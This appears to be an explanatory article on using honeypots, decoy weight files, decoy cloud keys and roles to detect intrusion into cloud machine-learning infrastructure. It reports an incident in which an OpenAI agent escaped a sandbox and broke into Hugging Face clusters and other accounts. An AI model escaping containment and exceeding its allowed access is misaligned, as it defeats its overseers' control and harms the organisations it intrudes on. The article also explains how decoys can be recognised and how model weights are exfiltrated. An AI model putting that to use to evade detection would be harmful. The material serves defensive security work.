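# Honeypots and decoy files as early warning of intrusion in cloud machine-learning infrastructure

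## What decoys are and what they protect in a cloud machine-learning environment

A decoy is a fake asset, such as a file, password, database record or entire server, that a defender plants to detect intrusions. Nobody in the organisation has a reason to use it, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, or at best someone looking where they should not. Defenders have used decoys since the 1980s. Organisations that train and run AI models on rented cloud computers can plant them among the model files, access keys and servers their work depends on.

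A honeypot is a decoy that behaves like a running computer or service. A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a file or an access key. Vendors also sell honeytokens as "canaries". A touch is any recorded contact with a decoy, whether somebody lists it, reads it or tries to use it. AI safety researchers also use "honeypot" to mean something different, a test that tempts an AI model to misbehave. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* by Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) is about this kind of test.

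### Why a touch is evidence

Lance Spitzner, a security architect at Sun Microsystems in the early 2000s, gave the standard statement of the reasoning. A honeypot offers nothing that anyone needs, so in theory it should receive no traffic, and any connection to it is most likely a probe or an attack. His May 2003 paper, *Honeypots*, illustrates the benefit with a honeypot that logs one megabyte of records a day where other tools log a gigabyte, and raises ten alerts where they raise 10,000. Those figures aren't measurements, but the logic is sound. An event is strong evidence of intrusion when intruders cause it far more often than everyone else does. Reading a file that no engineer or program needs is therefore strong evidence, unlike reading a training file, which engineers and their programs do all day.

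Ordinary monitoring has to distinguish attacks from legitimate traffic. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of honeypot research, that this is slow because a single log entry often contains too little information, and analysts must combine many kinds of log with knowledge of the particular network while the volume of data hides a careful attacker. A stolen key makes detection even harder, because the thief's requests can look just like the owner's.

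In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to find an intruder in its security records. The intruder was an AI attack agent, a language model with tools that carries out an intrusion largely by itself. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to sort the records and found the break-in by correlating several signals. By then, the agent had spent a weekend moving through several internal clusters. The log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events.

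Innocent contact with a decoy is rare, but it does happen, for example when backup software copies a decoy file, a security scanner opens it, or an employee strays into the wrong folder. In an article on honeytokens published by Symantec (2003), Spitzner described an employee who opens a fake research plan. The employee may be confused or may be stealing, and the defender needs other tools to find out which. *PHANTOM*, a paper on generating honeytokens (Weinberg, 2026), goes too far in calling any interaction with a decoy "an unambiguous policy violation", because backup software that copies a decoy violates no policy.

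Decoys have a second weakness, which Spitzner called their limited view, in that they record only activity that touches them. An intruder who goes straight to a real file triggers no alert, so a long period without alerts is poor evidence that nobody has broken in.

### Low and high interaction

Honeypots differ in how much they let an intruder do. A low-interaction honeypot only imitates a service. Spitzner's example is a fake file-transfer server that shows a login prompt, records the name and password the visitor types, and answers a fixed set of commands. Any other command usually produces an error message. This kind of honeypot takes few resources to run and gives the intruder no real system to take over, but it collects little information, and a skilled visitor can eventually recognise it.

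A high-interaction honeypot runs real software, such as a Linux machine with a working file-transfer server. It can capture the intruder's tools, keystrokes and methods, including ones that nobody anticipated. The intruder may take over the machine and use it to attack others, so defenders put a gateway in front that lets traffic in and restricts what goes out. Spitzner generally preferred low interaction for detection and high interaction for research and for investigating an attack. That division still makes sense for early warning, where the first contact matters most. Some recent designs try to avoid the trade-off between interaction and risk. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) describes honeypots in which a language model generates the replies, which gives high interaction at low risk to the defender's systems.

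A honeytoken needs no running service of its own and gives the intruder nothing to take over. If it is a key, it raises the alarm when the thief tries to use it, even from another country.

### From false project files to fake cloud keys

Decoys were in use before the current terms for them. In the late 1980s Clifford Stoll, tracking an intruder, invented a government project and filled it with realistic but false files. The intruder took so long to download and read them that Stoll had time to trace the connection, according to *Honeypot, Honeynet, Honeytoken* (Pouget, Dacier and Debar, 2003). The files also contained a postal address for requesting more documents, which drew the intruder into direct correspondence.

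Spitzner (2002), in *HOSUS (Honeypot Surveillance System)*, defined a honeypot as "a security resource whose value lies in being probed, attacked, or compromised". Pouget and colleagues found this too loose. A firewall is also expected to be attacked, but its value lies in the protection it gives, and on a strict reading, an unused server that nobody attacks would not be a honeypot. By May 2003 Spitzner had broadened the definition so that the value lies in "unauthorized or illicit use". This wording also covers documents and passwords, which can be misused without anyone attacking a machine.

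The word "honeytoken" was then three months old. Augusto Paes de Barros suggested it on 21 February 2003, on a mailing list about intrusion detection, for information that should never cross the network. Spitzner replied the same day in the thread *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS* (Spitzner, 2003), suggesting that defenders write a document with a title such as "payroll", put a unique tracking number in it, and set their detection tools to look for that number. The Symantec article added what became the classic example, a fake hospital record in the name of John F. Kennedy. Hundreds of staff may have permission to read the patient database, so permissions alone cannot expose a snooper, but no one has a medical reason to open that record.

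Weinberg traces the idea from Spitzner through "honeywords", decoy password entries that Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed, to Canarytokens, an online service that produces ready-made honeytokens, and then to honeytokens for cloud systems. Later work also adapted honeypots to the cloud. In *Active Deception Model for Securing Cloud Infrastructure*, Brzeczko, Uluagac and colleagues placed decoy servers on unused network addresses among real servers and scored each outside machine by its behaviour. Once a machine's score passed a threshold, the system steered its traffic away from the real servers. During about a month of exposure in December 2013, it identified 1,255 highly malicious machines and diverted 97.5% of their malicious traffic. The prototype ran on a university network and dealt with attackers arriving from the internet, who are easier to spot than someone who already holds a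 valid key.

Despite this history, most organisations have treated decoys as an extra. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) describes several waves of enthusiasm that faded, and has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require decoys. AI has revived interest in them. Tracebit, which sells decoys, cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in support of their use in *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) applies decoys to AI agents that exceed their assigned task.

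### The parts of a cloud machine-learning environment

An organisation that builds models in the cloud rents storage and machines from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud. Most of these environments contain the parts below.

| Part | What it holds or does | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Storage buckets | Online containers for training data and model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model | The weights, private data, or a chance to corrupt either |
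| Accelerator clusters | Groups of machines with graphics processors or similar chips, which do the training | Free computing |
| Notebooks | Web pages in which researchers write and run code | Code, stray keys and a place to run commands |
| Experiment trackers | Records of each training run, with its settings and results | Research know-how and the locations of weight files |
| Model registries | Catalogues of finished models and their versions | A guide to the most valuable weights, or a chance to swap in a tampered model |
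| Inference servers | Software that runs a trained model and answers requests to it | Free or resalable use of the model, and perhaps users' requests |
| Identities and keys | Accounts for people and programs, and the secrets that prove who they are | Entry to everything above |

Identities and keys connect the other parts. A training program reads a bucket by sending the provider a request signed with a key. The provider checks that the key is valid and that its identity has permission, then returns the data. A thief with the same key can send the same request from anywhere, unless the organisation has added restrictions. Many identities can also take on a role, which grants a temporary set of permissions, and a chain of roles may lead from a minor account to a powerful one.

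The provider keeps an audit log of which identity made which request, when and from where. The log distinguishes management events, which are actions on the cloud account itself, such as creating a user or a storage bucket, from data events, which are actions on stored content, such as reading a file. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* states that customers cannot turn off logging of its equivalent of management events, which includes the creation of machines and changes to permissions. AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* lists the reading, writing and deletion of stored files among data events, which AWS does not log by default and charges to log. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* describes a similar default, with an exception for the BigQuery database. An organisation that has never changed these settings may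 therefore have a record of someone creating the bucket that holds its model weights, but no record of someone copying the weights.

### What intruders may want

Model weights are a target specific to machine-learning environments. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without having paid to train it. A report by RAND, an American research institute, sets out five security levels for protecting them. Exfiltration is the security term for copying data out of an organisation's control. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, that made it possible. If a customer had deployed a poisoned model from a public source, that model could have exfiltrated the customer's other models and the adapters that hold their custom tuning. Google has fixed both flaws.

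Stolen computing and stolen model access are easier to turn into money. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes one operator who stole 53 planted AWS keys in six days and tried each one on Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out AI models, within ten seconds of taking it. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a "relay market" that resells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and bulk-registered accounts.

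An intruder may also want to corrupt training data or replace a model that others will download. Hugging Face checked its public models, datasets and software packages for tampering after the July intrusion and found none. An intruder may also use the environment to reach other systems. The Hugging Face intruder got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads, and then collected credentials that gave access to more clusters.

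The same case shows that an intruder's motive can fall well outside any list. The intruder was OpenAI's technology, which had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. Fortune (2026) reported that it had also broken into four accounts on four other services. The only customer content it opened at Hugging Face was five datasets that appeared to hold challenges and solutions from cybersecurity tests, according to the company's account in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

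### One intruder's route

Suppose an intruder wants the weights of a company's newest model and starts with no access. Most of the steps the intruder might take occurred in a real intrusion on 28 November 2025, which Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed for the security company Sysdig in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*.

An intruder first needs a key. In the Sysdig case, working keys were stored in publicly readable buckets, next to documents that the victim's AI models used for reference. Such leaks are common. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) cites a 2023 search of public code that found 1,681 working credentials, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Defenders can leave a fake key in the same kinds of places. If the intruder tries the fake key first, it triggers an alarm before they get into any real system.

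An intruder who has a real key next looks for what the account contains. The Sysdig intruder listed the contents of ten AWS services and then searched specifically for models, model servers and training jobs. A newcomer can hardly avoid this step, because the lists show what exists. Listing is weak evidence of intrusion by itself, since administrators' tools do it too, but a decoy that appears in the lists can attract the intruder to access it later, which is stronger evidence. The decoy could be a fake registry entry or a fake inference server.

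The intruder next looks for wider permissions. The Sysdig intruder tried and failed to take on roles named "admin" and "Administrator". If either had been a decoy, the attempt would have alerted the defender. The intruder then replaced the code of a small existing program that ran with administrator rights, making it issue a new key for an administrator's account. This happened within eight minutes of the theft of the first key. With those rights, the intruder took all the passwords and keys from the store where the company kept them. A fake password among them would raise an alarm when the intruder tried to use it, or as soon as the intruder read it if the defender monitors reads.

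The real intruder ran nine AI models at the victim's expense and started a machine with eight graphics processors, at $32.77 an hour, for purposes that Brucato and Clark could not establish. The imagined intruder instead finds the name of the weight bucket in the model registry and starts to copy its contents. The last decoys are meant for this stage, and can be a dummy weight file among the real ones or a whole bucket with a tempting name. Reading a file is a data event, so access to either decoy is logged only if the company has turned on logging for such events, and the real weights may already be on their way out by the time the intruder reaches a decoy.

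## Fake model-weight files and decoy storage buckets

An intruder who reaches a bucket of model weights usually lists its contents first, then opens a few small text files, and only then starts copying gigabytes of data. A defender can build the decoy in the same order, taking the most care with the file listing, because the decoy raises no alarm if nobody opens its files.

### What a bucket listing shows

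Software splits the weights of a large model into numbered files called shards. Hugging Face's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model (#1)* records the upload of a real model in thirty shards, from `model-00001-of-00030.safetensors` to `model-00030-of-00030.safetensors`. The shards hold 141,107,412,992 bytes of weights, or 70.6 billion parameters at two bytes each.

Thirty decoy weight files of identical size would look wrong to anyone who has seen the files of a real 70-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take about 140 GB, or an average of about 4.7 GB for each of thirty shards. In the real folder, twenty-nine shards range from 4.58 to 5.00 GB, with the same few sizes recurring in order through most of the set, and the last is only 2.10 GB. The sizes vary because the software never splits a tensor (a single table of numbers) between shards. It fills a shard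 until the next tensor would push it over a limit, then starts another.

The number of shards also depends on which version of the software saved the model. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the current version of its Transformers library splits only models larger than 50 GB, so a 141 GB model saved today with default settings would be split into about three files. An older Hugging Face documentation page gives the threshold as 10 GB, and the thirty-shard set is consistent with a 5 GB limit. It is therefore safest for a decoy to copy the shard pattern of the newest real model in the same organisation.

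A model folder also holds small files that must be consistent with the shards and each other. The sizes below come from the Hugging Face upload and from PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files*, which lists the files in a folder for one of Meta's models.

| File | Size in a real folder | What it holds | What it must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight shards | 141.1 GB in total | The model's numbers | The index and the configuration |
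| Index | 730 lines | The total size, and which shard holds each tensor | The shards |
| Configuration | 873 bytes | The number of layers, their width and the vocabulary size | The shape of each tensor |
| Generation settings | 189 bytes | Defaults for producing text | The tokenizer |
| Tokenizer files | Usually some megabytes | Rules for cutting text into the pieces that the model reads | The vocabulary size |
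| README and licence | 36.1 KB and 7.7 KB | A description and terms of use | The team's own habits |

### Building the folder

The defender first chooses names for the decoys. Thinkst, the company behind Canarytokens, has automated this for whole buckets. *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* explains that the company's service reads the names of a customer's buckets and some other resources, without looking inside them, and passes the names to Google's Gemini model. Gemini generates similar names and some more enticing ones, and the number of decoys depends on how many real assets the account has. In a footnote, Thinkst doubts that decoys generally need to blend in like this. Decoy weweights are easy to blend in, however, since a path such as `checkpoints/atlas-70b/release-candidate-3/` only has to follow the pattern of neighbouring paths.

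The word "decoy" should not appear anywhere an intruder might look. AWS publishes a template that creates a decoy bucket and several other decoys, and warns in its guide that the name a customer gives the template becomes part of the decoys' names. Labels on the bucket and comments in setup scripts can reveal a decoy just as easily.

The small files come next. A defender can copy the configuration and tokenizer from a public model, change the name, and write a README in the style of the team's others. The software that saves the shards writes the index automatically.

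The model registry also needs an entry, with a version number, an owner, some test scores and the path to the decoy. The entry's status should be one that automatic deployment ignores, such as "archived". Otherwise a release program could treat the decoy as the newest version and deploy it to customers.

The dates on a decoy file take some planning. MITRE's *Decoy File*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of defensive techniques, lists a file's checksum, dates, size and owner among the properties a defender can alter to make it more credible. A defender can change the dates on an ordinary disk, but S3, the AWS storage service, records the upload time of every file and does not let customers backdate it. The defender can instead upload the decoy on the day a real training run ends, or plant it early and let it age.

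### Inside a safetensors file

These shards use the safetensors format. Under Hugging Face's specification, a file begins with eight bytes that hold a whole number, N, with the least significant byte first. The next N bytes are a header in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions in the data. The tensors' values follow the header. The header may also contain a free-text field called `__metadata__`, according to Hugging Face's *safetensors 0.2.8*.

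None of this appears in a listing, which gives little beyond each file's name, size and date. But an intruder can read the header without downloading the whole shard. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how to fetch the first eight bytes with one request and the header with another. In the thirty-shard model, the headers and their length fields add up to 84,880 bytes, under 3 KB per shard. These requests help the defender because each one is a read of the decoy, even if the intruder is only checking whether the file is genuine.

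The header lets a careful intruder check the sizes exactly. The last shard of the Hugging Face model holds the output layer, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. Meta's Llama 3 models of this size have 128,256 entries and a width of 8,192. At two bytes per number, the layer takes 128,256 × 8,192 × 2 = 2,101,346,304 bytes. The shard is 2,101,346,432 bytes, and the extra 128 bytes are the length field and the header. Files written by the normal saving software pass this check automatically, but files that a defender assembles by hand may fail it.

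### What the storage costs

S3 lists the number of bytes it actually holds, so a defender can't make an empty file appear to be 4.7 GB and has to store the decoy at full size. Storing the whole 141.1 GB decoy costs only about $3.02 a month, or $36 a year. *S3 cost calculator* (Priyanka, 2026) gives a list price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month for standard storage in the US East region, checked in September 2026. AWS's official price page, *Amazon S3*, counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, so the bill is for 131.4 GB. The decoy would cost slightly less at the $0.020 used in the example in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*. A decoy the size of a trillion-parameter model would cost about $43 a month on S3.

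Storing the set in S3's Glacier Instant Retrieval class would cut the price further, to $0.004 per gigabyte, or about 53 cents a month. The class appears in the listing, though, so it suits only a model that is supposed to be in the archive. The organisation also pays $0.09 for each gigabyte a thief downloads over the internet once it has used up its free monthly allowance, or about $12 for a full copy.

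AWS's own template uses dummy files of a few megabytes at most, and the whole set of decoys costs under $1 a month. Files that small are enough to catch an intruder who opens everything, but one looking for a 70-billion-parameter model would probably skip them.

### What to put in the files

| Filling | Cost | How well it survives inspection | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes behind a valid header | $3 a month | Passes on sizes and headers, fails once someone looks at the numbers | Nothing |
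| An untrained network | $3 a month, plus one session on a large machine | Loads and runs, but produces gibberish | The design in the configuration file |
| A small working model under a false name | About 34 cents a month for 8 billion parameters | Answers questions, but an expert may recognise it | A model that is free elsewhere |

A fake file filled with random bytes still needs a genuine header. Without one, the loading software would read the first eight bytes as the header's length and almost certainly get a number far above the format's limit of 100 MB. Even with a header, a small sample of the data exposes the fake. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, about one random value in 256 is infinite or invalid, and roughly half have a magnitude above 2, many by many orders of magnitude, whereas real weights are mostly close to zero.

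An untrained network has the structure of a real model, but its weights still have their random starting values. Libraries such as Transformers can create one from a configuration file alone. The machine needs enough memory for the whole model, unless the defender writes a script that produces one shard at a time. The values look far more like real weights than random bytes do, although in common designs some layers contain only ones before training. A thief who doesn't notice this will discover the fake by loading the model and prompting it. The configuration is the only part worth stealing, so it should describe a public design rather than the company's unreleased one.

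A small working model is the decoy likely to fool a thief the longest. The defender takes an open model with a suitable licence and renames it as, say, a compact version of the company's flagship. The name has to suggest a small model, because 16 GB of files in a folder marked "70b" would look odd. The thief may still recognise the model, because Hugging Face publishes a checksum for each weight file in its public repositories, and an unaltered copy would match. Changing a few weights in each file would change the checksums, but the thief could still identify the model by comparing its weights directly with the original's.

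An untrained network is the best default decoy for early warning. The alert fires when someone first reads the file, so the contents matter only after that. A thief who has to load the model to discover that it is fake has already spent time copying 140 GB of random weights. A working model is worth the extra effort mainly for a defender who wants to see where the stolen copy goes.

### Who may read the decoy

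AWS does not log reads by default, so its template turns on data-event logging, but only for the decoy bucket and a decoy database table, which keeps the logging bill down.

The defender also has to decide whether reads should succeed. Many organisations have roles with overly broad permissions, such as permission to read every bucket in the account. If such a role can read the decoy, an intruder who holds it can copy the files, and the log records which identity made the request, from what address, and how much data left the bucket. The defender also learns that the role is too broad. The decoy should rely on existing permissions, because a new permission granted to make it reachable might also give the intruder access to real resources.

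Alternatively, the bucket can let identities list its contents but refuse every read. Listing has to stay possible, or the intruder never sees the tempting names. AWS records refused reads, and its template raises an alert for them as it does for successful ones (a later section covers the alert rules). The log then shows who tried, but not how much they would have taken. Refusal looks natural, since real weight buckets also deny access to most identities. But the intruder then moves on at once, possibly to the real weights, instead of spending hours on the fake ones. Refusing all reads is enough for an organisation that only wants a warning, but wasting the thief's time or planting a marked copy requires allowing some.

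In either case the decoy must hold no real secret, which is AWS's advice for all its decoys. This rules out using an old checkpoint or a weaker version of the current model as decoy weights. Either would be very realistic, but would give the thief something of value. A README copied from a real project may also reveal data sources or the names of internal machines.

The decoy should also be kept in a bucket, or at least a folder, that no routine job searches. AWS says that tools that check a bucket's settings don't trigger its alerts, but tools that read the files do. It gives the example of Macie, an AWS service that searches files for sensitive data and would set off a false alarm if it scanned the decoy. Backup software would also set off a false alarm on every full copy, and would add to the storage bill. A training job that resumes from the newest checkpoint it finds could load the decoy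 and waste expensive computing on random numbers.

### Why the files cannot report home

A stolen safetensors file can't raise an alarm from the thief's computer because it contains no code to run. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. Hugging Face created the format so that model files couldn't run code, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), and the format is now the default on the company's model-sharing site. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes an external audit, which found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

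Pickle, Python's older format for saving data, allows files to run code when someone loads them. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy that uses this weakness. NVIDIA's team inserted a short piece of code into a pickle model file. When someone loads the file, the code looks up a unique internet address, and the model then works as usual. Thinkst's servers detect the lookup and send an alert. NVIDIA published no trial results with the design, and it prefers safetensors where an organisation can use it.

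The code would run on a computer that the defender doesn't own, which many countries' computer-misuse laws forbid without permission. A defender can't assume that theft of the file counts as permission. The machine may not even belong to the thief, since intruders often work from computers they have taken over. NVIDIA suggests that the code could also collect details about the machine it runs on, which would add to the legal risk. The defender's own staff are also easier to attack with a malicious model file if they get used to model files that run code.

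The defender also cannot count on a stolen decoy file to send a signal. *WiP* (2024), a paper on combining several layers of deception, notes that decoy files with built-in beacons may send nothing if the thief reads them offline. Since version 2.6, the widely used PyTorch library has by default blocked arbitrary code in pickle files from running, so a beacon that relies on such code may not work. A lone pickle file also looks out of place in a company that has moved to safetensors.

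A decoy could also contact its owner through the Python code that some models include with their weights. This raises the same legal problems, and Transformers runs the code only if the thief sets the `trust_remote_code` option.

### Markers in a stolen copy

A file that can't send an alert can still be recognisable if it turns up elsewhere. The easiest marker is a random identifier in the `__metadata__` field, made to look like an ordinary build number. Recording a checksum of each shard also works and doesn't change the file. Both methods are fragile, because saving the model again can remove the identifier and will probably change the checksum.

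The weights themselves make a better marker. The defender can generate an untrained network from a secret starting value, called a seed. The same seed in the same software reproduces the same billions of weights, so the defender can compare a suspicious file with the original. The plus and minus signs of just 100 weights would all match by chance less than once in 10³⁰ comparisons. Most signs survive if someone converts the file to another format or rounds the weights to save space. If each bucket has a different seed, the defender can also tell which copy leaked.

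A marker in a fake weight file works only if somebody finds the stolen copy, and few people will publish or sell a model that produces gibberish. A small working model is more likely to circulate. If the thief offers it as an online service, outsiders see only its answers, so the marker has to be in its behaviour. The defender could train the model to give an odd, fixed reply to a secret phrase and later try the phrase on services that might be running it.

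### What makes a decoy file enticing

Research on decoy files has mostly dealt with documents and passwords. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) distinguishes how enticing a decoy is from how conspicuous, believable and realistic it is, and scores enticement with a method called Topic Semantic Matching. This method extracts the main topics of the real documents and measures how close the decoy's words are to them in meaning. An earlier method counted shared words and so missed paraphrases. The idea behind both is that an intruder searching for a topic should come across the decoy. A weight folder has little text to search, so the idea applies to its path, README and registry entry.

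*Honeyquest* (2024) uses a questionnaire to measure how enticing decoys are. It shows people a list of files that includes a decoy, such as `keys.json`, and asks them to mark what they would attack and what they would avoid. A decoy counts as enticing when people mark it for attack. The method is quick because nobody has to build the decoy, but respondents face none of the risk of a real intrusion.

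*Making Honey Files Sweeter* (2021) examined samples from about two dozen families of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files for ransom. A few of the more sophisticated variants chose files by size, date, type or content, so they skipped ordinary decoys, which had the wrong properties and garbage inside. The best argument for paying $3 a month for a full-size decoy is that a script looking for model weights could just as easily ignore every file under a gigabyte.

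The number of decoys also matters. *WiP* describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers who approved loans and could earn a larger commission by illicitly referring customers to a private lender. When a fifth of the loan requests were attractive fakes, the fakes exposed all the illicit referrals. But the players were working through a list they were given, and a weight thief who already knows the path to the real model may never look at the fakes.

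The most detailed numbers come from PHANTOM, the honeytoken generator by Weinberg, which makes fake credentials that fit a particular organisation. Its believability score is

B = 0.20 × format + 0.30 × context + 0.20 × statistics + 0.30 × human acceptance,

with each part between 0 and 1. Weinberg compared 32 PHANTOM tokens with 32 made from generic templates, covering eight types of credential and four invented organisations. PHANTOM averaged 0.778 and the templates 0.576. Format hardly differed (0.876 against 0.842). Most of the gap came from context (0.705 against 0.396), meaning that the tokens used the organisation's own names for its services and machines.

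These results are weaker than they look because no people took part. The "human acceptance" figure, which rose from 6.2% to 100%, comes from a formula that depends heavily on the context score. That score is higher when a token contains the organisation's own terms, which PHANTOM inserts by design. Putting the published component scores into the formula gives 0.835 and 0.433 instead of the published totals, probably because the acceptance figure is the share of tokens above a pass mark and not the score itself. The format check also wrongly expects AWS key identifiers to have 21 characters, as PHANTOM's do, when real ones have 20. An intruder's scanning tool that looks for the correct length could miss PHANTOM's keys. The experiment doesn't show that local names fool anyone, but the advice to use them is still sensible and also applies to bucket paths.

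No published trial appears to have tested fake weight files against human or AI intruders. The case for these files rests on the general logic of decoys and on results with other kinds of bait, so nobody yet knows how often a weight thief would open one.

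## Decoy credentials and decoy AI servers

An intruder reaches a weight file only after getting past the controls on its storage. Intruders find keys earlier, in the files of the first laptop or build server they search, and they have to try a key to learn what it gives access to. Most decoy keys are AWS access keys, which AWS issues and recognises but which grant no access to anything.

### Why a key with no permissions still raises an alarm

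An AWS access key consists of an identifier and a secret for signing requests. AWS checks first that the key is valid and then that the identity it belongs to has permission for the request. A decoy key is valid, but its identity lacks permission, so AWS refuses the request and records it in the audit log with the key's identifier, the action, the sender's IP address and the name of the sending program. The thief sees an "access denied" message, which real keys with narrow permissions also produce.

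The security company Rapid7 (2016) published instructions for making such a key by hand. The defender creates a user with no permissions, preferably in an AWS account unrelated to the company's real systems, and sets an alert on failed requests. SPACECRAB, a free toolset from the software company Atlassian, automated this and gave every key a policy that denies all actions on all resources. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission, so the key stays harmless even if someone later adds its user to a group that has permissions.

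`GetCallerIdentity`, which asks AWS whom a key belongs to, succeeds even if a policy denies it. According to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity*, this is because the error message for a refused request would contain the same information. The defender can still detect the call because AWS logs it like the others, and thieves often start with it because it looks harmless and shows whether a key works. The reply includes the account number, so if the decoy keys are in a separate account, a thief who knows the victim's usual account numbers may notice an unfamiliar one. However, an unfamiliar number is weak evidence of a decoy, since large companies have many accounts.

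A few AWS requests leave no entry in the log. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a backup for these cases. AWS produces a credential report that shows when each key was last used and on which service. Thinkst's software reads this report on a schedule and raises an alarm if it shows a more recent use than the log does. These alarms can come late, because AWS generates a new report at most once every four hours, and they give little detail, because the report contains neither the sender's address nor the exact action. They may still point to a more dangerous intruder, because someone who makes only unlogged requests is probably trying to avoid detection.

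Thinkst keeps its decoy keys in its own AWS accounts, so a customer needs no AWS account and only has to save a text file. The customer depends on Thinkst's monitoring, whereas a defender using SPACECRAB runs the monitoring and has to notice if it breaks.

### One key for each place

A log entry for a decoy key shows that someone used it, but not where they found it. The sender's address seldom helps, since intruders commonly hide behind rented servers or virtual private networks. The defender can identify where a key was found by planting a different key in every location and recording which key went where.

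Bourke and Grzelak's *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* describes how SPACECRAB links an alert to the place where a decoy key was left. A script on a laptop requests a key from SPACECRAB, which stores the key's identifier in a database with a "Location" field for the place and an "Owner" field for the person who should deal with an alert. The script then saves the key where an intruder would look, for example in `~/Downloads/accessKeys.csv`. When somebody tries the key, another program finds its identifier in the log, looks it up in the database and adds the two fields to the alert, so the person on call knows which laptop to investigate first.

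Decoy credentials need descriptive labels. On a help page, Thinkst gives the example "AWS API keys on Jim's Laptop" and warns against labels such as "test", which mean nothing to whoever receives the alert a year later.

An alert from a decoy key can identify the computer an intruder got into only if the key is stored on that computer alone. Every engineer who copies a code repository also copies any key in it, and every machine started from a disk image gets any key saved in the image. An alert from such a key narrows the search to the repository or the image, but not to one computer. For servers, Atlassian addresses this by creating a new key whenever a machine starts.

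Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, plants some decoy keys among the secrets that all its GitHub repositories share and others among the secrets of a single repository, according to its *Canary tokens* (2025). A shared key serves as an alarm for the theft of secrets from any repository, while a repository's own key shows which one leaked.

A decoy credential exposed an intruder at Grafana Labs on 26 April 2025. A flaw in an automated GitHub workflow had given the intruder access to some of the company's secrets. The intruder checked them with TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds keys and tests whether they work. TruffleHog made the `GetCallerIdentity` call with a decoy, and the resulting alert revealed the entry point. Testing stolen keys is a routine step, so the decoy needed no special lure. Grafana Labs calls the decoys its primary signal and says it contained the intrusion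 within minutes. The intruder had reached secrets in five public repositories, but the company found no changes to its code and no access to its production systems. This is the company's own account, and nobody can know how soon other monitoring would have found the theft.

Grafana Labs replaces a decoy key once somebody has used it, because a thief may use it again or sell it. With a separate key in each location, it needs to replace only the used one.

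Bourke and Grzelak also tested how quickly thieves try keys they find. For about a week, they published a new decoy key every half hour on little-known public websites. On a code-hosting site, thieves tried 82% of the keys, always 30 minutes after publication, give or take 15 seconds. The regular delay suggests that automated searches found the keys as soon as the site indexed them. On a text-sharing site, thieves tried only 9% during the week, between 12 and roughly 48 hours after publication, although each page had about 60 views within minutes. These rates don't apply to a key on a private laptop, which far fewer people can see. But the delays suggest that decoy keys should stay active for a long time, because a thief may collect a key days before trying it.

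### Decoy secrets and roles in the real account

SPACECRAB's keys give access to an empty account separate from the victim's real one. Thinkst's infrastructure token, released in 2025, instead puts decoys inside the customer's real account to detect intruders who already have a working key. The decoys are storage buckets, database tables, message queues, and stored settings and secrets. The customer installs them with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files.

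A rule in the customer's account compares log entries with a list of known events on the decoys and forwards only the matches to Thinkst, so the other entries are not exposed. Once the design is complete, Thinkst deletes the identifier that let it read the names of the customer's resources. The decoys usually cost the customer less than $10 a month. The largest fixed charge is $0.40 a month for each stored secret.

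Anyone who can read the forwarding rule or the Terraform files can work out which resources are fake. A company should therefore let few identities read either, and keep the Terraform files out of the repository that all its engineers use.

A stored secret that contains a decoy access key can raise one alarm when an intruder reads it and another when they try the key. The second alarm shows an intent to use the key. An intruder who reads every secret in the store, as the one in the Sysdig case did, can't avoid the first alarm, but programs that routinely do the same, such as backup tools, would also trigger it.

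Decoy roles work differently, because an intruder takes on a role using an identity they already control. Each role has a trust policy, which lists who may take it on. A defender could create a role called `ml-prod-admin` whose trust policy admits nobody, and the log would record each failed attempt to take it on. Or the policy could admit every identity in the account while the role denies all actions. The intruder would then get a temporary key that permits nothing, and their next few requests would show what they were after. The second version needs more care, because the role becomes dangerous if somebody removes the denial and grants it real permissions.

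When someone tries to use a decoy role, the log entry shows which real identity they used, so the defender knows which account to lock. A planted key complements this by showing where the thief found it, though the thief may also have taken real keys that the alert doesn't reveal. AWS notes in its guide to decoy resources that the identity in the log may belong to an insider, malicious or careless, using their own valid credentials.

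### Keys for model APIs

Organisations that build AI products also hold keys for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. These keys let a program send prompts to a model and bill the key's owner. A defender can't read these providers' internal logs. Tracebit's *How do I detect the theft of an API key?* explains that a decoy key for an outside service works only if the provider offers a way to monitor that key separately. If it does, the defender can create a real key in an otherwise unused project, set the lowest possible spending limit and watch for any usage. This is less safe than an AWS key with all permissions denied, since a thief may get some free use of the model.

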